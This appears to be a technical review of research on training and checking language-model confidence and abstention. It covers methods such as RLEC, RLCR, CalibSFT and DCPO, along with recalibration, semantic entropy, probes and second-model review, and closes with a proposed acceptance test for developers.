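All three variants separated right answers from wrong ones better than GPT-5 did, and none lost accuracy compared with training on correctness alone. Part of the benefit carried over to SimpleQA's factual questions, where the equal-weight version raised AUROC from 0.56 to 0.70. Its decisions there were still poor: with a threshold of 50%, it chose correctly between answering and abstaining on 54% of the questions. Abstaining on every question would have been correct 94% of the time, because the model could answer only 5.8% of them correctly.

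*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) later also found a weakness on mathematics. It measured the share of questions a model could answer, starting with its most confident answers, before more than 5% of those answers were wrong. When Rodriguez and Rohrbach retrained the version that favours extreme targets, the share was 0% on the kind of mathematics it had trained on. This can happen even when a model has a good AUROC. If it gives its top confidence to a large group of answers and 6% of them are wrong, no threshold can bring the error rate down to 5%.

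Rodriguez and Rohrbach's own method, CARE, compares confidence across questions. It pools recent answers, finds the confidence threshold that would keep errors within a set limit, and rewards right answers for being above the threshold and wrong ones for being below it. Extra rewards encourage the model to use many different confidence values. With this training, the model could answer 42.4% of the mathematics questions within the 5% error limit.

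### How training lost the size of the penalty

In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (October 2026), He, He and colleagues return to training one model on stated targets. They trace Wu and colleagues' failure to a step in GRPO. After subtracting the group's average reward from each reward, GRPO divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of their spread. This division can remove the effect of the penalty's size.

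In a group where half the answers are right and half are wrong, raising the required confidence p from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the penalty for an error nine times larger but leaves the training signals unchanged. At p = 0.5, the rewards are 1 and −1, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives signals of +1 and −1. At p = 0.9, the rewards are 1 and −9, with an average of −4 and a standard deviation of 5, so the signals are again (1 + 4)/5 = +1 and (−9 + 4)/5 = −1.

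| Group of sampled answers | Signals at p = 0.5 | Signals at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Half right, half wrong | Right +1, wrong −1 | Right +1, wrong −1 |
| Half abstentions, half wrong | Abstention +1, wrong −1 | Abstention +1, wrong −1 |
| One third each | Right +1.22, abstention 0, wrong −1.22 | Right +0.82, abstention +0.59, wrong −1.41 |

The size of the penalty affects the training signal only in groups that contain a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. In those groups, a higher required confidence makes abstaining more attractive. Such groups were rare in He and colleagues' training and became rarer as it went on. Doubling the group size from 8 to 16 answers did not solve the problem.

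Their method, RLEC, makes three changes:

1. It subtracts the group's average but does not divide by the standard deviation, so an error at p = 0.9 produces a much stronger signal than one at p = 0.5.
2. It multiplies all the rewards for a given target by (1 − p)^b, because the original penalty grows without limit as p approaches 1 and would let the highest targets dominate training. With b = 1, a right answer earns 1 − p and a wrong one loses p. Since the same factor applies to every outcome, answering still pays only when q is greater than p.
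3. It raises b steadily from 0 to 1 during training. The differences between targets are therefore large at first, when the model has to learn them, and smaller later, when stability matters more.

The evidence for removing the division is strong. When He and colleagues put it back, the abstention rates for different targets became nearly the same again. The evidence for the gradual schedule for b is weaker. With b fixed at 1, the model failed to distinguish the targets, and with b fixed at 0, its abstention rates fluctuated sharply during training. But a fixed value of 0.5 scored slightly better than the schedule on most overall measures of calibration, and the schedule's main advantage was that it preserved the model's accuracy on hard mathematics. The researchers ran each version only once.

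The division can't explain why Mohamadi and colleagues' single model responded so weakly, because they used a variant of GRPO that leaves it out. Their training may have been too short, though nobody has tested this explanation. They trained for at most 150 steps, while He and colleagues trained for almost 600. He and colleagues' version with b fixed at 0.5 began to separate the targets clearly only after about 400 steps.

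### What the target delivers

He and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters on a mixture of mathematics and HotpotQA questions, some of which lacked the paragraphs needed to answer them. They tested the models on eight benchmarks with targets from 0 to 90%. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the smaller model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Abstention and accuracy hardly changed in models trained with TruthRL's reward or with Wu and colleagues' method.

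The single model also responds to small changes in the target. As the researchers raised the target one percentage point at a time on competition mathematics, the model abstained steadily more often, and its wrong answers fell much faster than its right ones. Learning to abstain reduced ability only slightly. With a target of 0, the smaller model got 57.4% of all the questions right, compared with 58.2% after ordinary training. Under the target payoffs, the larger model scored higher than RLCR, a method that trains models to report calibrated confidence, but the smaller model scored lower.

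But 81% is below the 90% target, so a user who asked for at most one error in ten answers would get almost two. At the matching penalty of 9 points per error, each answer would earn 0.81 − 0.19 × 9 = −0.9 points on average, so the user would do better with a model that never answered. Stating a target tells the model to be more careful, but its actual accuracy may be lower than the target. Anyone relying on the target should measure accuracy at several targets on their own questions and choose one that reaches the level they need, if any does.

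The overall average hides large differences between kinds of question. The smaller model met every target on grade-school mathematics. On SimpleQA Verified, it fell short by an average of 38 points over the ten targets, while a model that got every answer wrong would fall short by 45. The larger model fell short by 37 points there, although it almost always met its targets when the researchers pooled all eight benchmarks. Both models would have scored higher on SimpleQA Verified by declining every question. The training seems to have taught them to recognise doubtful reasoning much better than gaps in their knowledge.

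### Detecting indiscriminate abstention

A model can make fewer errors without declining the right questions. Wei and colleagues' comparison includes an extreme case, a model trained to write "I don't know" for every question it had failed in all 256 attempts. On grade-school mathematics, which was not part of this training, it declined 91.3% of the problems, while the original model had solved 83%. Only about 27% of the few answers it still gave were right, so it wasn't choosing to answer the problems it could solve. The TruthRL model declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

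A simple way to test a model's abstentions is to compare them with random ones. In the MATH experiment, the model trained without a penalty got 11.4% of the problems wrong. If it had declined a random 34.4% of all the problems, it would have gotten 7.5% wrong. The model trained with a penalty of 10 also declined 34.4% but got only 2.8% wrong, so its abstentions were far from random.

A more direct test is to grade answers to the declined questions, as Zong and colleagues did with best guesses. If the model abstains indiscriminately, accuracy on those questions will be about the same as on the whole set. Mohamadi and colleagues used their no-penalty model to supply the answers. It solved 88.5% of all the MATH problems but only 33.6% of those the penalty-1 model usually declined, which shows that the penalty-1 model tended to decline harder problems. It solved 75.2% of those the penalty-10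 model usually declined, so most of the additional problems that model declined were ones the no-penalty model could solve.

Comparing accuracy on declined questions with overall accuracy is less useful when a model declines nearly everything, because the declined questions are then almost the whole set. For example, the medical model with a penalty of 5 got 87% right on the few questions it answered, so it had picked out questions it knew. Yet its accuracy on the questions it declined was 47.6%, close to the overall 50.1%, which on its own would suggest that it declined questions indiscriminately.

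Wu and colleagues propose checking both the answered and the declined questions against the target, t. At least a share t of the answers should be right, and the model should have been able to answer less than a share t of the declined questions correctly. The second condition is too easy to meet when the target is high. A model that would get 85% of the questions right if it answered them all could decline every one and still pass at a target of 90%. The comparison with random abstention would reveal this problem.

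The model's stated reasons for abstaining don't help much in judging whether it should have abstained. Mohamadi and colleagues read 44 abstentions on logic puzzles, and in 59% of them the model cited the time or effort involved, with phrases such as "This is taking too long". It gave similar reasons whether it had avoided an error or skipped a puzzle that less cautious models usually solved.

Overall scores can also fail to show whether a model adjusts to its target. He and colleagues' version with b fixed at 1 abstained at nearly the same rate at every target, but its average shortfall across the eight benchmarks was 10.9 points, slightly better than RLEC's 11.4. A developer can detect this by running the same questions at several targets, much as the earlier check did with penalties of 1 and 100. Including a target of 0 also provides the model's answers to the questions it declines at 90%,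 so the developer can check how many of those answers are correct.

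## What calibration training changes and how far it carries over

When a model has learned to abstain, its user can tell only whether its confidence is above or below a target. Other methods train the stated confidence itself. Damani and colleagues developed one of the simplest, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). Its reward is correctness minus the squared error of the stated confidence, which is equivalent to the reward in Wu and colleagues' equal-weight version.

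### Results on questions like those in training

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions came with both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third with only one, and a third with neither. The model wrote its reasoning and answer, analyzed what might be wrong with them, and then stated its confidence as a number between 0 and 1.

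They compared it with their correctness-only model. They took that model's confidence from its own stated confidence, its token probabilities, a probe and two classifiers. Each classifier was a second 7-billion-parameter model that read the question and response and predicted whether the answer was right. One was trained with the logarithmic score and the other with squared error.

| Source of confidence | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Out-of-domain accuracy | Out-of-domain ECE | Out-of-domain AUROC |
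|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, stated | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness-only, stated | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness-only, classifier (logarithmic) | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness-only, classifier (squared error) | 63.0% | 0.09 | 0.65 | 53.9% | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Correctness-only, probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 53.9% | 0.38 | 0.53 |
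| Correctness-only, token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR cut ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by about one point. AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69, so the model's confidence was not only lower but also better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. The logarithmic classifier came close on both measures, and with 1,000 test questions, its slightly lower AUROC could be due to chance. On familiar questions, the main advantage of RLCR is that the same model answers the question and estimates its confidence, so no separate classifier is needed.

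The classifiers did better when the researchers trained on 15,000 mathematics problems instead. They matched RLCR's ECE of 0.10 and had a higher AUROC, 0.78 compared with 0.67. The correctness-only model's own estimates had an ECE of 0.26. Results also varied with the starting model. On HotpotQA, OLMo 2 had an ECE of 0.09 with RLCR, compared with 0.38 with correctness-only training, while Qwen3-8B improved less, from 0.36 to 0.23.

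Most of the improvement came from the training rather than the written analysis. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its average response shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Asking the correctness-only model for the same kind of analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. A developer who needs short responses can therefore leave the analysis out and keep most of the gain.

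### What remains on unfamiliar questions

RLCR's average ECE of 0.21 on the six out-of-domain sets is less than half that of the correctness-only model and about half that of the untrained one. But this average includes large errors in opposite directions. The last column of the table below gives the Brier score the model would get if it stated its overall accuracy on a set as its confidence in every answer.

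| Questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score, constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 41.5% | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 45.4% | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
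| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

On SimpleQA, the model was far too confident. On CommonsenseQA, it got 91.3% right, so its average confidence could exceed its accuracy by at most 9 points, and most of its error there was underconfidence. The correctness-only model had an ECE of 0.09 on the same questions because it was nearly always close to certain, which happened to be about right for an easy test.

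The RLCR model had learned something about which of its answers were doubtful, but much less about how hard each subject was for it. Its confidence beat the constant only on TriviaQA. A developer who can grade a sample of answers from each subject could recalibrate the model separately by subject, which would correct its average confidence in each and keep its ranking of answers within each.

On one SimpleQA question, about who won an oceanography award in 2018, both models made up a name. The model trained only for correctness gave 100% confidence. The RLCR model gave 25%, after writing that the person it had named was not well known in the field. The lower confidence gives a user good reason to distrust the answer, but 25% is still high for a made-up name.

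### Choosing among several answers

Software can also use confidence to choose among several attempts at the same question. In an ordinary majority vote, it samples several answers and picks the most common one. Damani and colleagues weighted each vote by the model's confidence. If three attempts give one answer at 30% confidence each and two give another at 60% each, the first answer wins the ordinary vote by three to two, but the second wins the weighted vote by 1.2 to 0.9.

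Averaged over seven question sets, the weighted vote was more accurate than the ordinary one. It also beat picking the single most confident answer and two methods based on token probabilities. Sampling several analyses of one fixed answer and averaging their confidence helped much less, because the estimates for a given answer mostly agreed.

Confidence estimates for different answers to the same question were less consistent. If only one answer to a question can be right, the model's confidence in all the answers it proposes should add up to at most 100%. On HotpotQA the sums were close to 100%, but on unfamiliar questions they were often higher, so the model could be confident in two answers that contradicted each other.

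### Whether calibration costs accuracy

In the mathematics experiment, Damani and colleagues also tried a supervised warm-up before RLCR. They took the base model's solutions to 500 problems, had the larger model DeepSeek-R1 analyze the uncertainties in each, and trained the base model to imitate the result. With the warm-up, AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.67 to 0.78, matching the classifiers, but accuracy on five out-of-domain datasets fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

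This drop overstates how much knowledge the model lost. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning but then put an unrelated number in the answer field, a pattern apparently carried over from mathematics. Adding a line to the prompt that warned against this raised accuracy to 49.8%, but it also raised ECE from 0.18 to 0.21 and lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.62. The stray numbers may have been easy errors to recognise, which would have made the model's confidence look better than it was.

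RLCR without a warm-up may also lower accuracy on hard tasks. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) compared it with correctness-only training on Qwen3-8B. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, was 32.8% with RLCR and 40.0% with correctness-only training. On LiveCodeBench v5, a set of programming problems, accuracy was 26.7% and 32.0%, respectively.

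Their explanation assumes that right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. Training that makes right answers more likely then raises average confidence along with accuracy. An overconfident model needs lower confidence, so the calibration part of the reward works against the accuracy part. This argument describes the direction of individual training steps and doesn't prove that the finished model must be less accurate.

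Ma and colleagues' remedy, DCPO, applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and a calibration reward only to the confidence tokens. Across five sets of mathematics problems, DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.13, compared with 56.5% and 0.14 for RLCR. When they removed the separation between the two rewards, DCPO's accuracy fell to 57.3% and its ECE doubled to 0.26.

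The size of RLCR's accuracy loss depends on the comparison, though. The correctness-only model averaged 60.4% accuracy when its confidence was read from token probabilities, but 57.4% when it had to state its confidence. RLCR was only 0.9 points below the second figure. The AIME has just 30 problems, so a 7-point gap there is about two problems.

Other studies found little or no loss in accuracy. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also reports on training Qwen3-8B. Across eight sets of mathematics problems, accuracy was 65.3% with RLCR, 64.7% with DCPO and 64.2% with correctness-only training. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the RLCR reward lowered the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model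 by about two points at most, across four sets of questions. The average loss seems small, but the LiveCodeBench result is a reason to check the hardest tasks separately.

It is also unclear whether a developer can leave calibration until after ordinary training. Damani and colleagues took the model they had trained only for correctness, then trained just its analysis and confidence. This kept accuracy at 62.0% and lowered ECE on HotpotQA to 0.08, but AUROC reached only 0.53. Wang and colleagues had more success with a similar two-stage method called ReDoubt. On unfamiliar questions, its AUROC was 0.70 and its ECE was 0.24, compared with 0.69 and 0.31 for RLCR.

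### Confidence stuck at a few high values

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model produces. Wang and colleagues sampled responses from three recent small models and found that fewer than 5% had a confidence below 50%, even though many of the answers were wrong. When they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. The model kept switching between a few high confidence values.

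A model that almost never states a certain confidence value learns very slowly to use it, even when that value is correct. Suppose, as a simplified case, that the model chooses between only 95% and 40%, and its true chance of being right is 40%. Stating 40% then raises the average reward by 0.55² ≈ 0.30. If the model picks 40% with probability π, training pushes it towards 40% with a strength proportional to π(1 − π) × 0.30. This push is about 19 times as strong at π = 0.25 as at π = 0.01.

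The RLCR model's confidence also fell too little on harder problems. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Still, the final test results were better than the training curves suggest. The model's AUROC on mathematics was 0.82, compared with 0.72 for the untrained model.

The same problem can arise when a model states its confidence before it starts to reason. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) reports that such estimates can collapse to a handful of values early in training and never recover. To avoid this, the researchers first train the pre-reasoning estimate alone, so that it varies enough by the time they add the other rewards.

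### Supervised training on confidence labels

Supervised training can teach a model to use low confidence values that it would rarely produce on its own. Damani and colleagues note that this idea predates RLCR: in 2022, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to predict its confidence, using its measured accuracy as the label.

Wang and colleagues' version, CalibSFT, samples 50 responses to each question. It labels each response with the midpoint between the share of the 50 that were right and the response's own outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a problem in 20 of 50 attempts, the right responses get a label of 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2. The labels for that problem still average 0.4, the model's success rate on it.

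Most problems were either very easy or very hard for the model, so 61% of the labels were exactly 0 or 1. CalibSFT therefore draws the same number of responses for each label. It trains confidence on all the responses but reasoning only on the correct ones, so the model doesn't learn to imitate its own mistakes.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Mathematics accuracy | Mathematics ECE | Mathematics AUROC | Out-of-domain accuracy | Out-of-domain ECE | Out-of-domain AUROC |
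|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.34 | 0.72 | 45.4% | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| CalibSFT | 58.5% | 0.14 | 0.80 | 46.4% | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.14 | 0.82 | 44.0% | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 45.7% | 0.18 | 0.71 |

Training on supervised labels alone (CalibSFT) made the model much less overconfident on unfamiliar questions, but its confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones less well. RLCR fixed this problem, and the two stages together did better than either alone on every measure except out-of-domain accuracy, where CalibSFT alone was slightly higher.

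This warm-up also avoided the accuracy loss that Damani and colleagues saw. Their examples contained another model's analyses and no confidence labels, while CalibSFT uses the model's own responses and skips the faulty reasoning. The two teams also used different models and data, so it isn't certain which difference mattered.

### Correcting the reward model

An earlier fix targeted overconfidence from training on human preferences. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that reward models gave higher scores to responses that expressed high confidence, regardless of quality. They proposed two changes to PPO, a reinforcement learning method then common for such training. PPO-M trains the reward model to prefer high confidence only when the response is good. PPO-C leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts its scores during training. Both lowered ECE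 while keeping accuracy, and the models still followed open-ended instructions well.

These fixes matter wherever a reward model still scores answers, as in open-ended writing. They can't be enough for a model that also trains on mathematics or code with an automatic checker. A reward for correctness alone doesn't favor confident wording, yet the model Damani and colleagues trained with one still nearly always expressed certainty. For that kind of training, the developer has to change the correctness reward or train confidence separately.

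### What the trained confidence follows

Calibration training seems to build on a signal that the model already has. According to *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training mainly changes how the model's late layers turn this signal into a stated confidence number. After training, the model gave low confidence for most of its errors, and its reasoning was no less accurate.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, investigated what the signal is. They gave ten small open-weight models multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic, and had them answer without reasoning. This let the researchers compute two quantities for each question directly from the probabilities the model assigned to the options. Accuracy is the probability of the right option. Output consistency measures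 how concentrated the probabilities are, wherever they fall:

Consistency = 1 + (Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)/log M

Here pᵢ is the probability of option i and M is the number of options. Consistency is 1 if the model always picks the same option and 0 if it picks at random. In the examples below, option A is right.

| Probabilities of A, B, C and D | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
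| 1%, 97%, 1%, 1% | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.25 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same consistency, although the model is almost always right in one and almost always wrong in the other. If its confidence depends only on consistency, it must be equally confident on both questions. Recalibration can't separate them, because the recalibrated confidence is still a function of consistency. Such a model can learn to give lower confidence when its answers vary, but it can't distinguish an error it makes every time from an answer it consistently gets right.

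To find out which quantity trained confidence follows, the researchers added a probe and small trainable components to each model and trained them to predict the model's accuracy on a question before it answered. They tested the models on subjects left out of training. For example, they trained models on law, physics and other subjects, then tested them on history, philosophy and computer science.

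The models' written estimates had almost no correlation with accuracy before training (0.04), while the probe's estimates after training had a correlation of 0.73. Some of this gain may come from switching from written estimates to a probe rather than from the training itself.

On science and medicine, those estimates followed consistency more closely than accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on held-out medical subjects, they correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model gave high estimates to many questions on which it reliably chose a wrong option. On arithmetic, the pattern reversed, and the estimates correlated at 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. The held-out arithmetic questions were easy multiplications, which closely resembled the sums and harder multiplications used in training.

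Yax and colleagues suspected that this similarity explained the difference, and tested the idea in two ways. First, they tried each trained model on all the sets of questions. Models trained on arithmetic followed accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. Models trained on science or medicine followed consistency on every set, including arithmetic, so arithmetic questions alone don't make a model follow accuracy.

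Second, they measured how similar each of 38,581 test questions was to its 100 nearest training questions. The less similar the question, the closer the estimate tended to be to consistency rather than accuracy. The correlation was moderate (0.49), and the similarity measure came from a single model.

The order in which the models learned supports the same explanation. Early in training, their confidence estimates came to follow the consistency of their answers. Later, the estimates followed accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but still followed consistency on held-out science and medical subjects. The models seem to learn how often they are right on familiar material, much as an outside observer could, and to rely on the consistency of their answers elsewhere.

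A probe at the end of the network might be copying the answer probabilities the model is about to produce, so the researchers repeated the experiments with a probe halfway through. Its estimates were less accurate, with an average correlation of 0.55. They still tracked consistency, but their close match with accuracy on arithmetic largely disappeared.

The result may not apply fully to RLCR. The models in this study estimated their accuracy before answering and did no reasoning, whereas an RLCR model can use its own reasoning and may detect a contradiction in it. When a model has learned a fact wrongly, its reasoning may contain no contradiction. This could be one reason RLCR did so poorly at separating right from wrong answers on SimpleQA.

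### What the leading laboratories report

All these experiments used small open-weight models, and there is much less public evidence about the most capable ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the reports for nine recent models and found no calibration results, so the reports don't show how post-training affected calibration. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes honesty and fewer hallucinations as core training objectives. It says the card counts calibration as part of honesty, including not guessing when confidence is low. These aims don't show which training method the company used or how well the result carries over to new subjects, so anyone who depends on a model's confidence has to test it.

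### An acceptance test for a trained model

The developer should first compare accuracy before and after training, using the same questions and the same request for a confidence. The questions should include the hardest tasks the model will face, where Ma and colleagues found the largest drops in accuracy, and some unrelated to the training data. If accuracy falls, the developer should read some of the wrong responses, since the fault may be in the answer field rather than the reasoning.

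The second check is calibration on held-out subjects. The developer should keep whole subjects out of training, because a random split would leave questions similar to the test questions in the training set, and the model may have learned how accurate it is on those. The held-out subjects should include one that is easy for the model and one that is hard. For each, the developer compares average confidence with accuracy and calculates AUROC. RLCR would fail this check on SimpleQA and CommonsenseQA, although its average looks good. The trained model should also beat the original model with recalibrated confidence, which takes far fewer resources to produce.

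The third check is for errors that the model makes consistently. The developer asks each question ten times and keeps the questions that get the same answer at least nine times. Testing only the wrong answers in this group would make any model look overconfident, so the developer has to compare them with the right ones.

Suppose the group has 500 questions and the model's usual answer is right on 450 of them. A model that states 90% confidence on every question is calibrated on the group but has an AUROC of 0.5. An AUROC clearly above 0.5 within the group means the model's confidence helps to tell right answers from wrong ones in a way that consistency doesn't. If the AUROC stays near 0.5 on held-out subjects, asking the model again won't expose the errors, and the developer needs evidence from another source, such as retrieved documents or a different model.

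## Checking confidence from outside the model

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and get the confidence estimate from outside it. The options range from applying a formula to the model's stated confidence to having a person read the answer. The table lists them roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Check | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | Graded answers from the same subject | Which of the answers at a given confidence are wrong |
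| Repeated samples | Several times the computing | Errors the model makes every time |
| Probe or classifier | Graded answers and, for a probe, access to the model's activations | Errors unlike those in its training data |
| Second model | Another model call or agent run | Errors both models make |
| Tests, sources, proofs | Something to run or compare the answer with | Whatever the test, source or formal statement leaves out |
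| Human review | A qualified person's time | Errors the reviewer accepts because the model sounds right |

### Recalibration

The two most common recalibration functions work on the log-odds of the stated confidence c, logit(c) = log(c/(1 − c)), and turn the result back into a probability with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)):

Temperature scaling: new confidence = σ(logit(c)/T)

Platt scaling: new confidence = σ(a × logit(c) + b)

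A temperature T above 1 pulls every confidence towards 50%. Platt scaling can also move all of them up or down through b.

In the earlier worked example, the model was right on 70% of the 60 answers it gave at 90% confidence and on 50% of the 40 it gave at 60%. The log-odds are 2.20 and 0.41 for the two confidence levels, and 0.85 and 0 for the actual success rates. Platt scaling fits both levels exactly with a ≈ 0.47 and b ≈ −0.19, turning 90% into 70% and 60% into 50%. Temperature scaling has only one number to adjust, and its best fit, T ≈ 2.66, turns 90% into about 70% and 60% into about 54%.

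Temperature scaling cannot move a confidence from above 50% to below it, which matters for weak models. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) tested eleven small models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The smallest Qwen2.5 model correctly answered 22.4% of the questions about common misconceptions, with an ECE of 0.63. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE only to 0.28, while Platt scaling lowered it to 0.06.

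Both functions keep the answers in the same order (provided a is positive), so they leave AUROC unchanged, like the shift in the worked example. After Platt scaling, Gemma 3 12B had an ECE of 0.05 on Shen's science questions, but its AUROC was 0.51, so its confidence was almost useless for finding errors.

Recalibration works very well on questions like those used to fit it, but less well on new subjects. In *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), Platt scaling fitted on half of the PopQA answers from a small Llama model cut ECE on the other half from 0.57 to 0.01. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) studied models that rate other models' answers on eight kinds of task, from mathematics to summarising. When they applied a Platt function fitted on one kind of task to another, it did harm in 34% of cases. Fitting a temperature on just 16 graded answers from the new task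 reduced that to 9%.

They also prove that no method can guarantee good calibration on a new subject from ungraded answers alone. Two subjects can look identical until someone grades the answers, so a function that suits one may be badly wrong for the other. A developer who moves a model to a new subject should therefore expect to grade at least a small sample of its answers.

### Agreement among repeated samples

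Recalibration treats all answers with the same stated confidence alike, but repeated sampling can distinguish between them. The software asks the model the same question several times and uses the share of matching answers as the confidence. Counting matches is easy for multiple-choice questions, but free-text answers have to be matched by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer.

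Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by grouping answers by meaning. They sampled ten answers and put two in the same group if each implied the other, as judged by a language model. They then calculated

Semantic entropy = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If ten answers about which protein a drug targets split six to four between two proteins, the entropy is 0.67. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.3 if all ten differed.

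The method needs no graded answers. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, its average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for both an entropy measure that ignored meaning and a trained classifier. It sometimes groups answers incorrectly, for example by treating a full date and the year alone as different answers.

Sampling can only reveal errors that vary from one attempt to the next. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers, with 50 samples per question in each run. On graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was no less accurate, but it reached that level of agreement less often (62% of cases), and its majority answer was wrong in 36% of those.

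GPT-4.1 is now old, but a smaller check on three Claude models, up to Opus 4.7, found a similar pattern. Combining agreement with token probabilities catches some additional errors, but *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports that consistently confident errors remain hard to detect. *HACK* (2025) found more errors with high agreement when sampling was less random, so developers should keep the randomness setting fixed when comparing results.

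### Probes and separate classifiers

A probe adds almost no computation per answer because it uses activations the model already computes, while a separate classifier requires running a second model. Both can learn to recognise errors the original model makes consistently, if their training data contain similar ones. Both often do much worse on unfamiliar questions, as Damani and colleagues found with their classifiers.

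A probe can learn shortcuts. If wrong answers in the training set tend to be longer, for example, the probe may learn to detect length. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues, 2026) tried to prevent this by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to predict whether the word was accurate. Right and wrong answers each got both words equally often, so answer length no longer helped the probe.

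The table shows AUROC for Gemma 2 2B, with both probes trained only on TriviaQA.

| Questions | Ordinary probe | Probe with added "True" or "False" |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| HaluEval | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| PopQA | 0.54 | 0.65 |

The new probe did better in five of six tests on unfamiliar questions across three small models. The two probes also read the activations at different points in the text, so the labelling may not explain all of the gain.

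A probe can make its prediction before the model answers. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained probes on trivia questions alone and found that the probes predicted success on other sets of factual questions better than the models' stated confidence did. Long reasoning makes early prediction harder. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a simple linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64 for gpt-oss-20B with high reasoning effort, and a more complex probe reached 0.76.

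In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two open-weight models judge whether programs were correct, then tested ways to predict when those verdicts were right. No method transferred reliably from one benchmark to another. When the programming language changed instead, a probe that used only the activations controlling the verdict stayed 0.09 AUROC ahead of token probabilities for Qwen3-Coder, but no method stood out for gpt-oss-20B.

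Methods that predicted whether the program itself was correct transferred better between benchmarks, mostly because they recognised hard problems. They were much worse at ranking programs written for the same problem. Such a probe can therefore help a developer decide which tasks need checking, but it is a poor way to choose among several attempts at one task. Agreement between sampled programs had no consistent advantage over a single reading, and on long agent tasks it takes much more compute because each extra sample requires another full run.

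### A second model as reviewer

A second model can review an answer and accept or reject it, but it catches an error only if it doesn't make the same one. Suppose two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. The share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If one model accepts 10% of false claims, another accepts 5%, and their errors are independent, both would accept 0.5% of false claims. If the weaker model also made every error the better one made, both would accept 5%, and the weaker model would catch none of the better model's errors.

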